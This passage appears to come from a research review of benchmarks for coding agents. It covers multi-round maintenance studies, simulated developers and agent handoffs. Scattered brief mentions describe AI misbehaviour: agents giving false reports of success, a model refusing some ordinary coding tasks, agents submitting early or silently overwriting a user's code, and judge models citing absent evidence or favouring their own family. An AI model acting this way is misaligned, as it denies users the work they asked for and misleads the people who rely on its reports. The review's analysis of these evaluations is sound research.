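MiMo-V2.5-Pro's scores in the full results look wrong. It scored 7.9% on SR and 17.3% on MT@4, while every other model scored higher on SR than on MT@4. Shen and colleagues point out that 60% of its multi-round failures came in round 1. That would explain a low MT@4, but not why the model did even worse when it started from correct code. The single-round runs could have had a technical fault, since MiMo is the only model the paper lists with an OpenRouter connection, but the paper doesn't report any fault. Until someone repeats the runs, these scores are poor evidence about MiMo.

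### How weaker and stronger agents fail

Shen and colleagues had a model label the failed rounds, then checked the labels by hand. In the build program, an agent would miss a requirement if it never added `--keep-going`. It would cause a regression if its edit for round 5 broke how results are stored. It would leave stale behaviour if old code still started new targets after a failure, even though the user had withdrawn that rule.

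Missed requirements account for 87% to 90% of failures among weak, middling and strong agents. The groups differ more in when they fail. In the weakest group, 57.4% of failed runs ended in the first fifth of the task, compared with 14.4% in the strongest. Weak agents therefore reach few of the later rounds in which the user reverses a requirement, and have fewer chances to leave stale code behind.

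The types of failure also vary with the kind of change. Regressions make up 2.4% of failures in extension rounds and 11.2% in correction rounds. In conflict rounds, 14.9% of failures involve stale behaviour. Some of the more striking figures for strong and middling agents come from very few cases. Regressions caused six of the strongest group's 17 failures in round 2 (35%), and stale behaviour caused five of the middle group's 22 failures in round 5 (23%).

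The labels contradict the blog post's claims that regressions are "the real bottleneck" and that agents rarely fail because they can't build a feature. However, some regressions may have been labelled as missed requirements, because that category includes behaviour the user asked for earlier and still wants. Regressions may also matter more in other kinds of maintenance. *SWE-CI* (2026), which measures whether an agent's code still works after future changes, found that 20 models had particular trouble controlling regressions.

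In four of the tasks that Shen and colleagues wrote, a specification file holds the lasting requirements. Agents averaged 50.1% on these four and about 21% on the others. The post also says that agents that kept a document of the requirements more than doubled their success, but the document was part of the task. Such a file might well help, but this comparison can't establish that, because there are only four such tasks and their content differs from that of the others.

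### What the gap between the scores measures

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the decline over many rounds to the state of the agent's own workspace, based on the gap between SR and MT@4. But each run stops at its first failure, which would lower MT@4 even if inherited code were no handicap.

A toy calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose an agent has a 77% chance of passing any round, whoever wrote the existing code, and a task has nine rounds, close to the benchmark's average. Its SR is 77%. In a single run that stops at the first failure, its chance of passing round 1 is 77%, rounds 1 and 2 is 0.77² = 59%, and all nine is 0.77⁹ = 10%. The average over the nine rounds is about 34%. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes every round through i is 1 − (1 − 0.77ⁱ)⁴, and the average rises to about 70%.

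Opus 4.7 has almost the same SR as this imaginary agent, but its MT@4 is 54% rather than 70%. This 16-point difference could arise even if inherited code had no effect, because the 70% figure assumes that the four attempts succeed or fail independently. In practice, a model that misreads a requirement once will often misread it again. If all four attempts always failed at the same round, the extra three would add nothing, and MT@4 would be 34%, well below the real score. The stopping rule and the similarity between attempts could together account for the whole gap.

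Even if inherited code causes no problems, differences in difficulty can narrow or widen the gap between SR and MT@4. If an agent passes every round of some tasks and no round of the others, stopping early doesn't lower its score, so the two scores are equal (apart from the different weighting). If it always passes seven of the nine rounds and always fails the other two, which could be anywhere in the task, its SR is 78% but its average MT@4 is only 26%.

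For the same reason, the decline over the rounds is weaker evidence than it looks. Averaged over the 13 models, the MT@4 pass rate falls from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5, whereas SR stays between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. No run can pass round 5 unless it has passed round 4, so the multi-round rate has to fall or stay level over those rounds. Dividing each round's rate by the one before gives the share of surviving combinations of model and task that pass the next round:

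| Round | MT@4 pass rate | Share of survivors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | – |
| 2 | 36.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 93% |

The last column rises, whereas it would tend to fall if an agent's own code became steadily harder to work with. The rise doesn't prove that inherited code is harmless, because mostly strong models and easy tasks are left by round 5.

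In the paper's multi-round runs, 57.0% of failed rounds were solvable from the reference code, but this is less direct evidence than it seems because the agent probably never tried most of those rounds. The count covers 21,234 failed rounds, while the paper's analysis of first failures covers only 3,342 failed runs, and each run stops at its first failure. More than 80% of the failed rounds would then be automatic zeros for rounds after the stop. SR averages 51% across the 13 models, so about half of any untried rounds should be solvable anyway. In round 1, where automatic zeros are impossible, the share is only 15.0%. Even that 15% must come from chance differences between runs, because round 1 has no inherited code.

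To measure how much an agent's own earlier code hurts its later work, an evaluator would give the agent the same later task twice, starting once from correct code written by developers and once from its own code. Both runs need the same tests, number of attempts and access to earlier conversation. The evaluation also has to continue after the agent fails a task. Both runs start the first task from identical code, so the difference between their results on that task shows how much results vary by chance.

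### Several linked bugs

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of the same name that comes close to this design. The benchmark contains 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects, arranged in 100 chains in date order. Nearly all the chains have three bugs, and the developers' fixes within a chain change some of the same files, functions or classes. The agent works through the whole chain even if it fails to fix one of the bugs.

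Jin and colleagues ran every chain in three conditions. The table gives the share of bugs that GPT-5.5 resolved, averaged over three ways of managing its context.

| Starting code | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes, new session | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Agent's own earlier fixes, same session | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

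The three conditions give almost the same result for the first bug, as expected. Later bugs are no harder with the developers' code, but with the agent's own code the success rate falls between the first bug and the third, by more than half in new sessions and by about two-fifths in the same session. Across all seven models and all positions, the average drops from 58.9% to 36.5%. The stopping rule can't be the cause of the drop, because the runs continue after the first failure.

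Keeping the conversation history helped GPT-5.5, but the average for all seven models was nearly the same with it (36.9%) as without it. Summarising the history made the drop larger. An agent's memory of its earlier work doesn't fix problems in the code, although it may help a strong model work around them.

An agent can cause later failures by changing too much code or too little. In one chain, the developers' fix edited four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, the developers changed five files, while the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed because it relied on the developers' other changes. When Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to a single shared file, the agent's change had been too small about nine times as often as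 it had been too large.

Many of those small changes may have been reasonable. If the developers also reorganised three files that the report never mentioned, an agent that fixed only the reported bug still did what the user asked. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes could not have inferred what later tests would require.

ChainSWE's scoring may also exaggerate the problem. A bug counts as resolved only if its pass-to-pass tests pass as well, and these can include tests for earlier bugs in the chain. An agent that failed to fix the first bug could then fail the second even with a correct fix. Jin and colleagues say the agent "broke working code" in 40% of the later failures they attribute to the chain, but in some of those cases the code may never have worked in the agent's workspace.

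Success on whole chains supports this reading. Agents resolved every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from the developers' code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own. An agent can complete a chain only if all its earlier fixes passed their tests, so successful runs never build on a failed fix. The three-point difference is small next to the 22-point drop for individual bugs, which suggests that most of that drop comes from earlier failures.

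### Unrepaired failures or poor code

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests that explanation directly. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes each, drawn from 50 Python projects. Pan, Zhang and colleagues ran five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models each. Each agent did every later task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own. Each task began in a new session, so only the code carried over.

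In one example, Claude Code's first change to a program split the program's input into lines incorrectly. When the agent started the second task from its own code, it reused the faulty logic and failed. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

Pan and colleagues scored each later task twice, once on the new task's tests alone and once on cumulative tests. They also separated cases where the agent's inherited code already failed an earlier test from cases where it passed every earlier test.

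| Agent's inherited code | Later tasks | Pass all tests, from developers' code | Pass all tests, from agent's own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Building on its own code made an agent 5.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, since on the first task, where both runs had the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. With cumulative tests, the drop increases to 14.0 points.

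Much of that increase comes from how the tasks are scored. In two-thirds of the cases, the agent started from code that already failed an earlier test, and it almost never repaired the failure, which nobody had asked it to do. But agents also solved fewer of the new tasks in these cases, even when the earlier failures aren't counted.

In the last row, where the agent's code had passed all the earlier tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. Leaving out the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved makes little difference to this result, and the 95% interval then excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point for the agent's code. On this evidence, agents have trouble with their own code mainly because it doesn't work, and much less because it is badly written.

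In the invoice project, it would help to add a test for the correct date as soon as the agent has fixed the bug, and to have the agent run it after every later change. Pan and colleagues also recommend keeping earlier tests passing, but the agents in their study never saw the tests used to evaluate them. A project needs good tests of its own for the advice to work.

The study provides less evidence about changing requirements, because only 14 of its 200 later tasks modify behaviour from earlier in the sequence. Most of the others extend that behaviour or are unrelated to it. The changes are also small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version. Three small changes may be too few for bad design to cause problems.

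### Code that works but gets worse

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent's code over a longer period. It has 36 problems of three to eight stages each, with 196 stages in total. The agent starts with an empty folder and chooses its own design. In one problem, it writes a program that searches Python code, and later has to add JavaScript, C++ and several other languages. If the agent has scattered rules for Python throughout the program, it will have to rewrite much of the code.

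Each stage has a strict score, which requires all old and new tests to pass, and an isolated score, which leaves out the tests from earlier stages. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of stages on the strict score and 28.1% on the isolated one, so nearly half of the stages where its new work was correct failed because of an older requirement. A third score includes only the behaviour that the specification states or shows. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% on it, so most of its failures involved unusual inputs, error handling or earlier features. No model passed every stage of any problem.

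Orlanski and colleagues also measure the quality of the code, whether or not it passes. Their measure of "erosion" starts with cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with every branch. They give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. Each small function has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, so the ten together also have a mass of 160, and erosion is 50%. Erosion rises if the agent keeps adding branches to the large function. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

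Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines. The model wrote nearly the same code for each of seven command-line options, when one shared helper function would have been enough. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) similarly found that agents' reuse of their own earlier functions fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between the second turn and the last, even though they still read those functions.

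Human projects get worse more slowly than agents' projects. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and rose over time in 53% of the projects. Agents' erosion grew about five times as much per stage as human erosion did per sampled commit, but that comparison is uneven because a stage adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit may change a few lines in a mature one.

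It is less clear that eroded code causes later failures. SlopCodeBench never runs a later stage from clean code, so it can't separate the effect of the agent's earlier work from the difficulty of the new request. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Orlanski and colleagues prompted agents to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The same prompt made two other GPT models' code cleaner without improving their strict scores. If erosion were a major obstacle, the cleaner programs should have passed more stages.

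The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from the task and hidden a benefit of cleaner code. Researchers could test for this benefit directly by having a developer tidy a program that an agent had extended several times, without changing what the program does, and then giving the agent the same next request with the original and tidied versions.

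## Simulated users in coding tests

The benchmarks in the last section fix their requests in advance, which works when the requests don't depend on what the agent has just done, as in the rounds of EvoCode-Bench. But many of a developer's messages respond to the agent's work. Suppose a recorded session about the date bug contains three messages: "The export looks off", "The dates are right now, but you've broken the amounts", and "Good, now add JSON". If an evaluation harness sends the same messages to a new agent that hasn't broken the amounts, the second message describes a fault that doesn't exist, and the agent may damage working code while looking for it. If the new agent has asked which column looks off, the second message doesn't answer the question.

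A simulated user is a model that plays the developer and responds to what the agent has done. The idea comes partly from customer-service tests such as τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which a model with written instructions plays a customer. The score depends on the final state of the company's database and on whether the agent gave the customer the right information. The idea also draws on *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which is about the trouble models have when the details of a task arrive over several messages.

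### Four design decisions

The designer of a simulated user has to decide what the user may reveal, when it speaks, how it talks and whether it can look at the agent's files. If the simulated user has access to the correct fix, it may give the answer away. If it never mentions a detail that the hidden tests require, the agent fails for lack of information. If it sees only the agent's closing message, it will accept a false report of success.

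Four benchmarks from 2026 make these choices differently: *UserSWE* (Wu and colleagues), *SWE-INTERACT*, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues) and *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues). The date bug comes from *UserSWE*.

| Benchmark | What the user may reveal | When the user acts | Manner | View of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserSWE | Facts from a fixed list | After each user turn, until the tests pass | Eight personas, which can change during a session | Hidden-test results and the agent's reply |
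| SWE-INTERACT | The full task, one correction at a time | When the agent sends a message | A terse senior developer | Can search and read the files |
| SWE-Together | Requests from a recorded session | After a user turn, if the agent's work calls for it | Based on the recorded user | A summary of the turn and its changes |
| SWE-Touch | An edit that conflicts with the task | When the agent opens the relevant code | A short message about the edit | Changes the files |

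### UserSWE: fixed facts, changing manner

UserSWE has 72 tasks from 42 projects. Fifty are single issues from earlier benchmarks, and the other 22 are pairs of linked issues. In the paired tasks, the user mentions the second issue only after the agent has fixed the first, so these tasks need at least two user turns.

Each task has an information pool, a list of details the user may reveal. For the date bug, it would include a precise symptom (exported dates are a day early), a vague one (the export looks off), a correct guess at the cause (a double time-zone conversion) and a wrong guess (the template). The program that writes the pool can see the developers' fix, so a separate check keeps out names the fix introduced. The pool then stays the same for every agent.

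After each user turn, the simulated user chooses from the pool by a fixed rule. If the agent has asked a direct question, the user answers it. Otherwise the user reports the most serious visible failure, then any missing core behaviour, and finally edge cases.

The user's manner is chosen separately. Each of the eight personas combines a clear or vague description of the symptom with one of four views of its cause. The last two columns give the share of real sessions that opened in each way.

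| View of the cause | If the agent disagrees | Clear symptom | Vague symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps describing symptoms | 53.0% | 22.9% |
| Correct guess | Accepts a better explanation | 19.0% | 0.9% |
| Wrong guess, held loosely | Drops it after a reasoned objection | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong guess, held firmly | Drops it only after seeing a test, the code or a reproduction of the bug | 1.5% | 0.2% |

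Wu and colleagues took these figures from 20,859 sessions with one company's internal coding assistant, of which 13,530 changed code. A model labelled the sessions, and the researchers read ten from each category and agreed with all of those labels. They also measured how often users switched between personas, and used those rates to sample a sequence of personas for each task before any agent ran. Every agent therefore gets the same sequence on a given task.

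Wrong guesses make up less than 3% of the openings in these sessions, or about two of the 72 tasks, which limits what UserSWE can show about mistaken users. An agent that always believed the user's diagnosis would probably lose few points.

### Judging every user turn

One user turn in UserSWE goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the user's message and works on the project.
2. The evaluation harness runs the hidden fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests.
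3. A judging model records which requirements the agent has met and drafts the user's next message.
4. A reviewing model from another company accepts the verdict and the message or rewrites them.
5. If every test passes, the session ends. Otherwise the agent receives the new message.

GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, swap the roles of judge and reviewer between tasks. The reviewer rewrote 40.9% of the judge's decisions overall, with rates of 62.4% when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed and 25.4% when Opus 5 did. Each model reviewed only the other's work, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be the stricter reviewer or Opus 5 the less careful judge. A rewrite doesn't necessarily change the verdict. In one case, the judge had cited evidence that wasn't in the test log and drafted a message containing details a user wouldn't know. The reviewer corrected both but kept the verdict that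 the task was unfinished.

The models must accept a passing test result, but can sometimes replace a test that fails. Suppose the hidden test for the date bug calls `format_export_date`, the function name used in the developers' fix, but the agent has named its correct function `export_date`. The test fails because it can't find the name. The judge may then propose a new version that calls the agent's function and still expects 1 March. This earns an "equivalent pass" if the new test passes on the agent's code, breaks no pass-to-pass test and fails on the original project, and if the reviewer agrees that it checks the same behaviour.

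About half of these requests (51.2%) succeeded. Since 62 were refused, about 65 must have succeeded across the 792 runs (11 agents on 72 tasks). Even if each success had decided the result of a different run, equivalent passes would account for only about 8% of the results. But the replacement tests can be looser than the originals. In one approved case, the reviewer noted that the replacement had dropped some of the original checks.

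### Scoring the number of turns

UserSWE reports the share of tasks an agent resolves and a length-discounted score, which is higher when the agent needs fewer user turns. If K is the number of turns allowed and k the number used, a resolved task scores:

(K + 1 − k) / K

Tasks with two issues allow eight turns, and tasks with one issue allow five. An agent that resolves a two-issue task in three turns scores (8 + 1 − 3) / 8 = 0.75. An unresolved task scores zero.

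A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. On the date bug, with five turns allowed, an agent that fixes the problem immediately scores 1. If it asks a useful question and then fixes the bug, k is 1.5 and the score is 0.9. If it makes a wrong fix before the right one, it scores 0.8. Asking a question raises the score if it prevents a failed attempt, and lowers it slightly if the agent could have fixed the bug without asking.

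The table gives the four agents with the highest discounted scores.

| Model | Resolved after 1 turn | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |

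Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, having resolved 23 of the 50 tasks (46%) that an agent could finish in that time. It refused some tasks, which count as unresolved. GPT-6 Astra rises from last of the four after one turn to first after eight, but it finishes only one task ahead of Opus 5, which could easily be chance in a set of 72. Opus 5 has the best discounted score because it resolves more than half the tasks within two turns.

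Someone who wants to send one message and come back to finished work would choose an agent differently from someone who expects to discuss the work. But a large gain over later turns doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is good at conversation. The simulated user picks its messages with the help of the hidden tests, so each new message also reveals that something is still wrong. In one session, a user asks for a way to get a date object as text. The agent adds an option with a fixed format, and the user says the format should be selectable. The agent adds that too, and the user replies that calls with an argument named `pattern` still fail. The third attempt passes. The first two attempts did what the user had asked for so far, although the agent might have been able to guess the argument's name from the rest of the project.

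A control condition would help separate these effects. The agent would get the complete issue at the start and, after each failure, only the message "It still doesn't work". If Astra improved as much in that condition, its gains would come mainly from having more attempts.

### How much the persona matters

Wu and colleagues compared their changing user with one who always describes the symptom clearly and guesses the cause correctly. Four agents worked through the 50 single-issue tasks with each user.

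| Model | Clear, correct user | Changing user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

Only 19% of the real sessions opened with an ideal user, and 0.72% stayed that way for five turns on the same issue. Three of the four agents did better with this user, and the fourth, Kimi K3, did worse. The differences are small, but a benchmark that relies on an ideal user probably makes most agents look somewhat better than they are.

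A second comparison shows larger differences but is harder to interpret because it compares different tasks. Fable 5.1 averaged 0.656 on the 55 tasks with a clear opening and 0.388 on the 17 with a vague one, but the vague group may contain tasks that are harder for Fable for other reasons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher on the tasks with vague openings, even though it scored lower with the changing user on identical tasks.

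### A user who inspects the code

In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user can check the agent's work. It runs in its own container and can search and read the agent's files, but it can't run tests or edit anything. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues built the benchmark by converting 75 tasks from three single-prompt benchmarks, and they kept the original tests and scoring criteria.

The simulated user in SWE-INTERACT opens with a short, vague request, approves any reasonable plan, and then raises one problem at a time as it reviews the code. This imitates the most common type of user in SWE-chat, a senior developer who writes briefly and cares about details. The simulated user leaves many decisions to the agent, and if the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the user answers only one or tells the agent to slow down. SWE-INTERACT is therefore a poor test of whether asking thorough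 questions at the start would help.

Agents did much worse with this user than with a full specification. To find out why, the researchers tried a neutral user without the persona, and two different models playing the terse developer. The table combines the results.

| Agent's model | Full specification, no user | Neutral user | Terse user, played by Opus 4.7 | Terse user, played by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
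| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

*SWE-INTERACT* attributes the drop to the difficulty of working with a user who reveals requirements gradually. The results with the neutral user make that explanation less convincing. Four of the five models showed most or all of the drop with this user, who, in the paper's example, gives nearly all the requirements in the first message. GPT-5.5's score fell by 18.7 points with the neutral user and by another 4 with the terse one.

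One possible cause is that simulated users leave out details when they restate a specification. The hidden tests check exact names and argument formats, which an agent can copy if it has the original text. In one task, the tests expected a function to work with one argument, but the user described two without saying that the second was optional. When a model classified the reasons for 287 failed runs, missing information of this kind made up about 12% of the labels, while programming errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. An evaluator could measure the effect of restating by having the user paste in the original specification and keeping everything else the same.

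Some failures are clearly the agent's fault. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user could raise anything else. With Opus 4.7 playing the user, it had about three exchanges per task, while the other agents had six to eight. A single-prompt test would not reveal this behavior.

### Rebuilding recorded sessions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues built SWE-Together by filtering 11,260 recorded sessions between real users and coding agents down to 109 tasks. They kept those with a public project, a clear goal and a result they could check locally. Fewer than 1% of the sessions qualified, so we can learn little from SWE-Together about vague or open-ended work.

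For each task, a model infers what the original user wanted and what prompted each later message. After every user turn, the simulated user reads a summary of the agent's work and decides whether to send a message. By default it stays silent and the agent continues. In the invoice example, the simulated user would complain about the amounts only if the new agent's amounts were wrong.

SWE-Together also measures how much correction an agent needs, counting an explicit correction as 1 and a gentler hint as 0.2. It ran seven models in OpenCode, twice on each task. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs with an average correction score of 1.38, while MiniMax M2.7 succeeded in 40% with an average of 2.17. Across the seven models, those that succeeded more often tended to need less correction (correlation −0.92).

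Wu, Zhao and colleagues take this correlation as support for their hypothesis that stronger agents need less intervention. Some of the correlation is almost automatic, because the user has more to correct when an agent makes more mistakes. The number of corrections is more useful for comparing agents with similar success rates, but it differs little between them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 58% of runs and needed 1.59 corrections.

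The success rates depend on a judging model, which scores each result against a list of goals and can use test results as evidence. Only 73 of the 93 recorded solutions passed the same scoring. About a third of the unmet goals concerned the agent's conduct, such as explaining a change to the user, and a patch alone can't meet those goals.

### When the user edits the code

Developers also change the code themselves. Tan and colleagues found user edits in 59% of the SWE-chat sessions. In SWE-Touch, while the agent is working, the simulated user makes a small edit that conflicts with the task.

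Suppose the agent has just opened the date function, which converts the time zone twice. The user changes the first conversion to use the server's time zone instead of the customer's, and tells the agent. Deleting the second conversion would have fixed the bug before this change, but now the dates will still be wrong. Before using an edit, Tan and colleagues check that the hidden tests fail with the edit alone, pass with the developers' fix alone, and fail with both together. The harness tries to apply the edit when the agent reads or changes the relevant code, up to three times in a run.

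On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the edits lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points. The two strongest models lost little, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, which moved it from third place to eighth.

The controls are a strength of this study. Harmless edits changed the average for seven models by only 0.1 points, while conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2, so confusion over a file changing mid-task does not fully explain the drop. In a smaller comparison of four models, sending the messages without touching the code had no consistent effect. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the user edited the code silently and 12 when the user also announced the change, so its problem was not just failing to notice the edit.

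Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model usually solved without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Opus 4.8 left the conflict in place in only 17.2% of its failures. More often (37.9%), it replaced the user's code with something that was also wrong.

Keeping the user's code may not always be a mistake. If a developer has just changed a line and said so, a cautious agent might leave the change alone and explain that it conflicts with the original request. Many developers would prefer that to an agent that silently reverses their work. SWE-Touch counts it as a failure because it scores only the final code. A fairer test would let the agent point out the conflict and have the user decide.

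### Do simulated users resemble real ones?

All of these results depend on how well a model simulates a developer. The most direct evidence comes from customer service. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used shopping tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. When they changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

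People then played the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen to cover six levels of difficulty. The average success rate across these levels was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with participants in the United States. Results at individual levels differed more. The agent had never completed the hardest tasks with a simulated customer, but it completed 30.8% of them with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0%. Some of this difference is expected because five simulated runs per task give only a rough measure of difficulty. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulation predicted its results less accurately for the first group.

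*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

Neither study involved coding, but SWE-INTERACT shows a similar sensitivity. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 when Opus 4.7 played the user, but Opus 4.8 led by almost seven points when GPT-5.5 played the user. These are single runs of 75 tasks, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, giving every agent the same simulated user doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because the order might change with a different simulated user.

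One approach in coding benchmarks is to base the simulated user on real sessions, as UserSWE does with its personas. This makes the user's manner more realistic, but the researchers wrote the rule for what the user says next, and the sessions come from one company. Another approach is to fix in advance the pool of facts the user can share, which stops the user from giving one agent more help than the pool allows. This makes comparisons more consistent but doesn't make the user more realistic.

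People have also checked whether simulated users seem realistic. Reviewers of UserSWE spent 50 hours reading messages before the agents received them, and changed the instructions or the information pool when a message seemed implausible. For SWE-Together, four annotators tried to pick the session with the real user from each pair. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%), so they did little or no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the messages look natural, but a simulated user can sound natural and still reveal more information than a real developer would, or reveal it sooner.

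A stronger check would be to have developers work with several agents on some of the same tasks, and to compare the agents' success rates and ranking with those from the simulation. None of the four coding benchmarks reports such a comparison. Until one does, their results are more useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as Kimi K2.6 submitting too early, than for predicting how much trouble real developers will have with an agent.

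Another problem with UserSWE is that its two judges, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also among the eleven models it ranks, placing first and sixth. Two other ranked models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, come from the same companies as the judges. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to rate their own family's work too highly. Their main protection is that executed tests decide whether a task is resolved, and equivalent passes need approval from both companies' models.

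The judging models still write the user's messages, and an agent might respond better to a model from its own family. SWE-INTERACT offers little support for this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored higher when the other company's model played the user, while Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with its own company's model. Wu and colleagues say other models can serve as judge and reviewer, so they could rerun some tasks with models from companies that have no agent in the ranking.

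## Handoffs between agents

The tests described so far follow one agent from the first request to the last. In practice, work also passes between agents, and "handoff" can mean any of three arrangements. In the invoice project, they might look like this:

- Transfer: the developer asks a general agent why exports are slow. The agent passes the conversation to a database specialist, which answers the developer directly from then on.
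- Delegation: the main agent asks a sub-agent to write the JSON export, waits for the result and reports to the developer itself.
- Takeover: an agent runs out of time halfway through the date fix, and another agent continues from the unfinished code.

| Arrangement | What the receiving agent gets | What a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The whole conversation, or a filtered version | The right specialist, the right arguments, earlier instructions still followed |
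| Delegation | A written brief, usually with access to the same files | Every necessary detail in the brief, an accurate report back to the user |
| Takeover | The files, perhaps with notes or a log | The remaining work done, no completed action repeated, nothing broken that already worked |

### Transferring a conversation

A model transfers work to another agent by calling a tool. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an agent that can pass work to a "Database agent" has a tool named `transfer_to_database_agent`, according to the SDK guide *Handoffs*. Inspect uses the same `transfer_to_` prefix, according to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*. A tester can therefore use a trace assertion to check whether the agent chose the right recipient. The tests should also include cases that need no transfer, as with tests of permission requests.

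Developers can make the transfer tool require arguments, such as a reason for the transfer. The SDK checks their format and raises an error if they are missing, but it can't check whether they are correct. If the developer asked for JSON and the agent passes on "CSV", the format check still succeeds, so the test has to compare the value with the request.

By default, the specialist sees the whole conversation, but a filter can change what it sees, for instance by removing earlier tool calls. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, in the SDK's code reference, describes how to shorten the next model's input while keeping the session history complete. A tester who reads only the saved session might then find an instruction that the specialist never received. The request that the SDK sent to the model is better evidence of what the specialist saw.

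Inspect also shares the conversation by default, but it removes system messages because one agent's instructions can confuse another. If the rule about migrations is in the general agent's system message, the database specialist won't receive it and may edit a migration without knowing the rule exists. The specialist does receive the rule if the developer gave it in an ordinary message. A test of whether instructions are passed on in a handoff should cover both cases.

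Removing tool calls creates a different risk. The general agent may already have emailed the customer a corrected export, and a specialist that can't see that call may send the email again. If the sandbox has a mock email service, the tester can count the messages to check for duplicates.

Tool names in a trace can be misleading. In Docker's agent software, the `handoff` tool passes a conversation to a specialist, while `transfer_task` delegates a subtask and collects the result, according to Docker's *Handoff Tool*. Someone who searches the trace for "transfer" to find handoffs would find delegations instead.

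### Delegating a subtask

When a main agent delegates a task, it remains responsible for replying to the user. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends delegation for limited jobs such as summarising a text. In Inspect, an agent used as a tool receives a single piece of text and returns only its last message. It doesn't see the conversation, so the main agent has to include everything relevant in that text.

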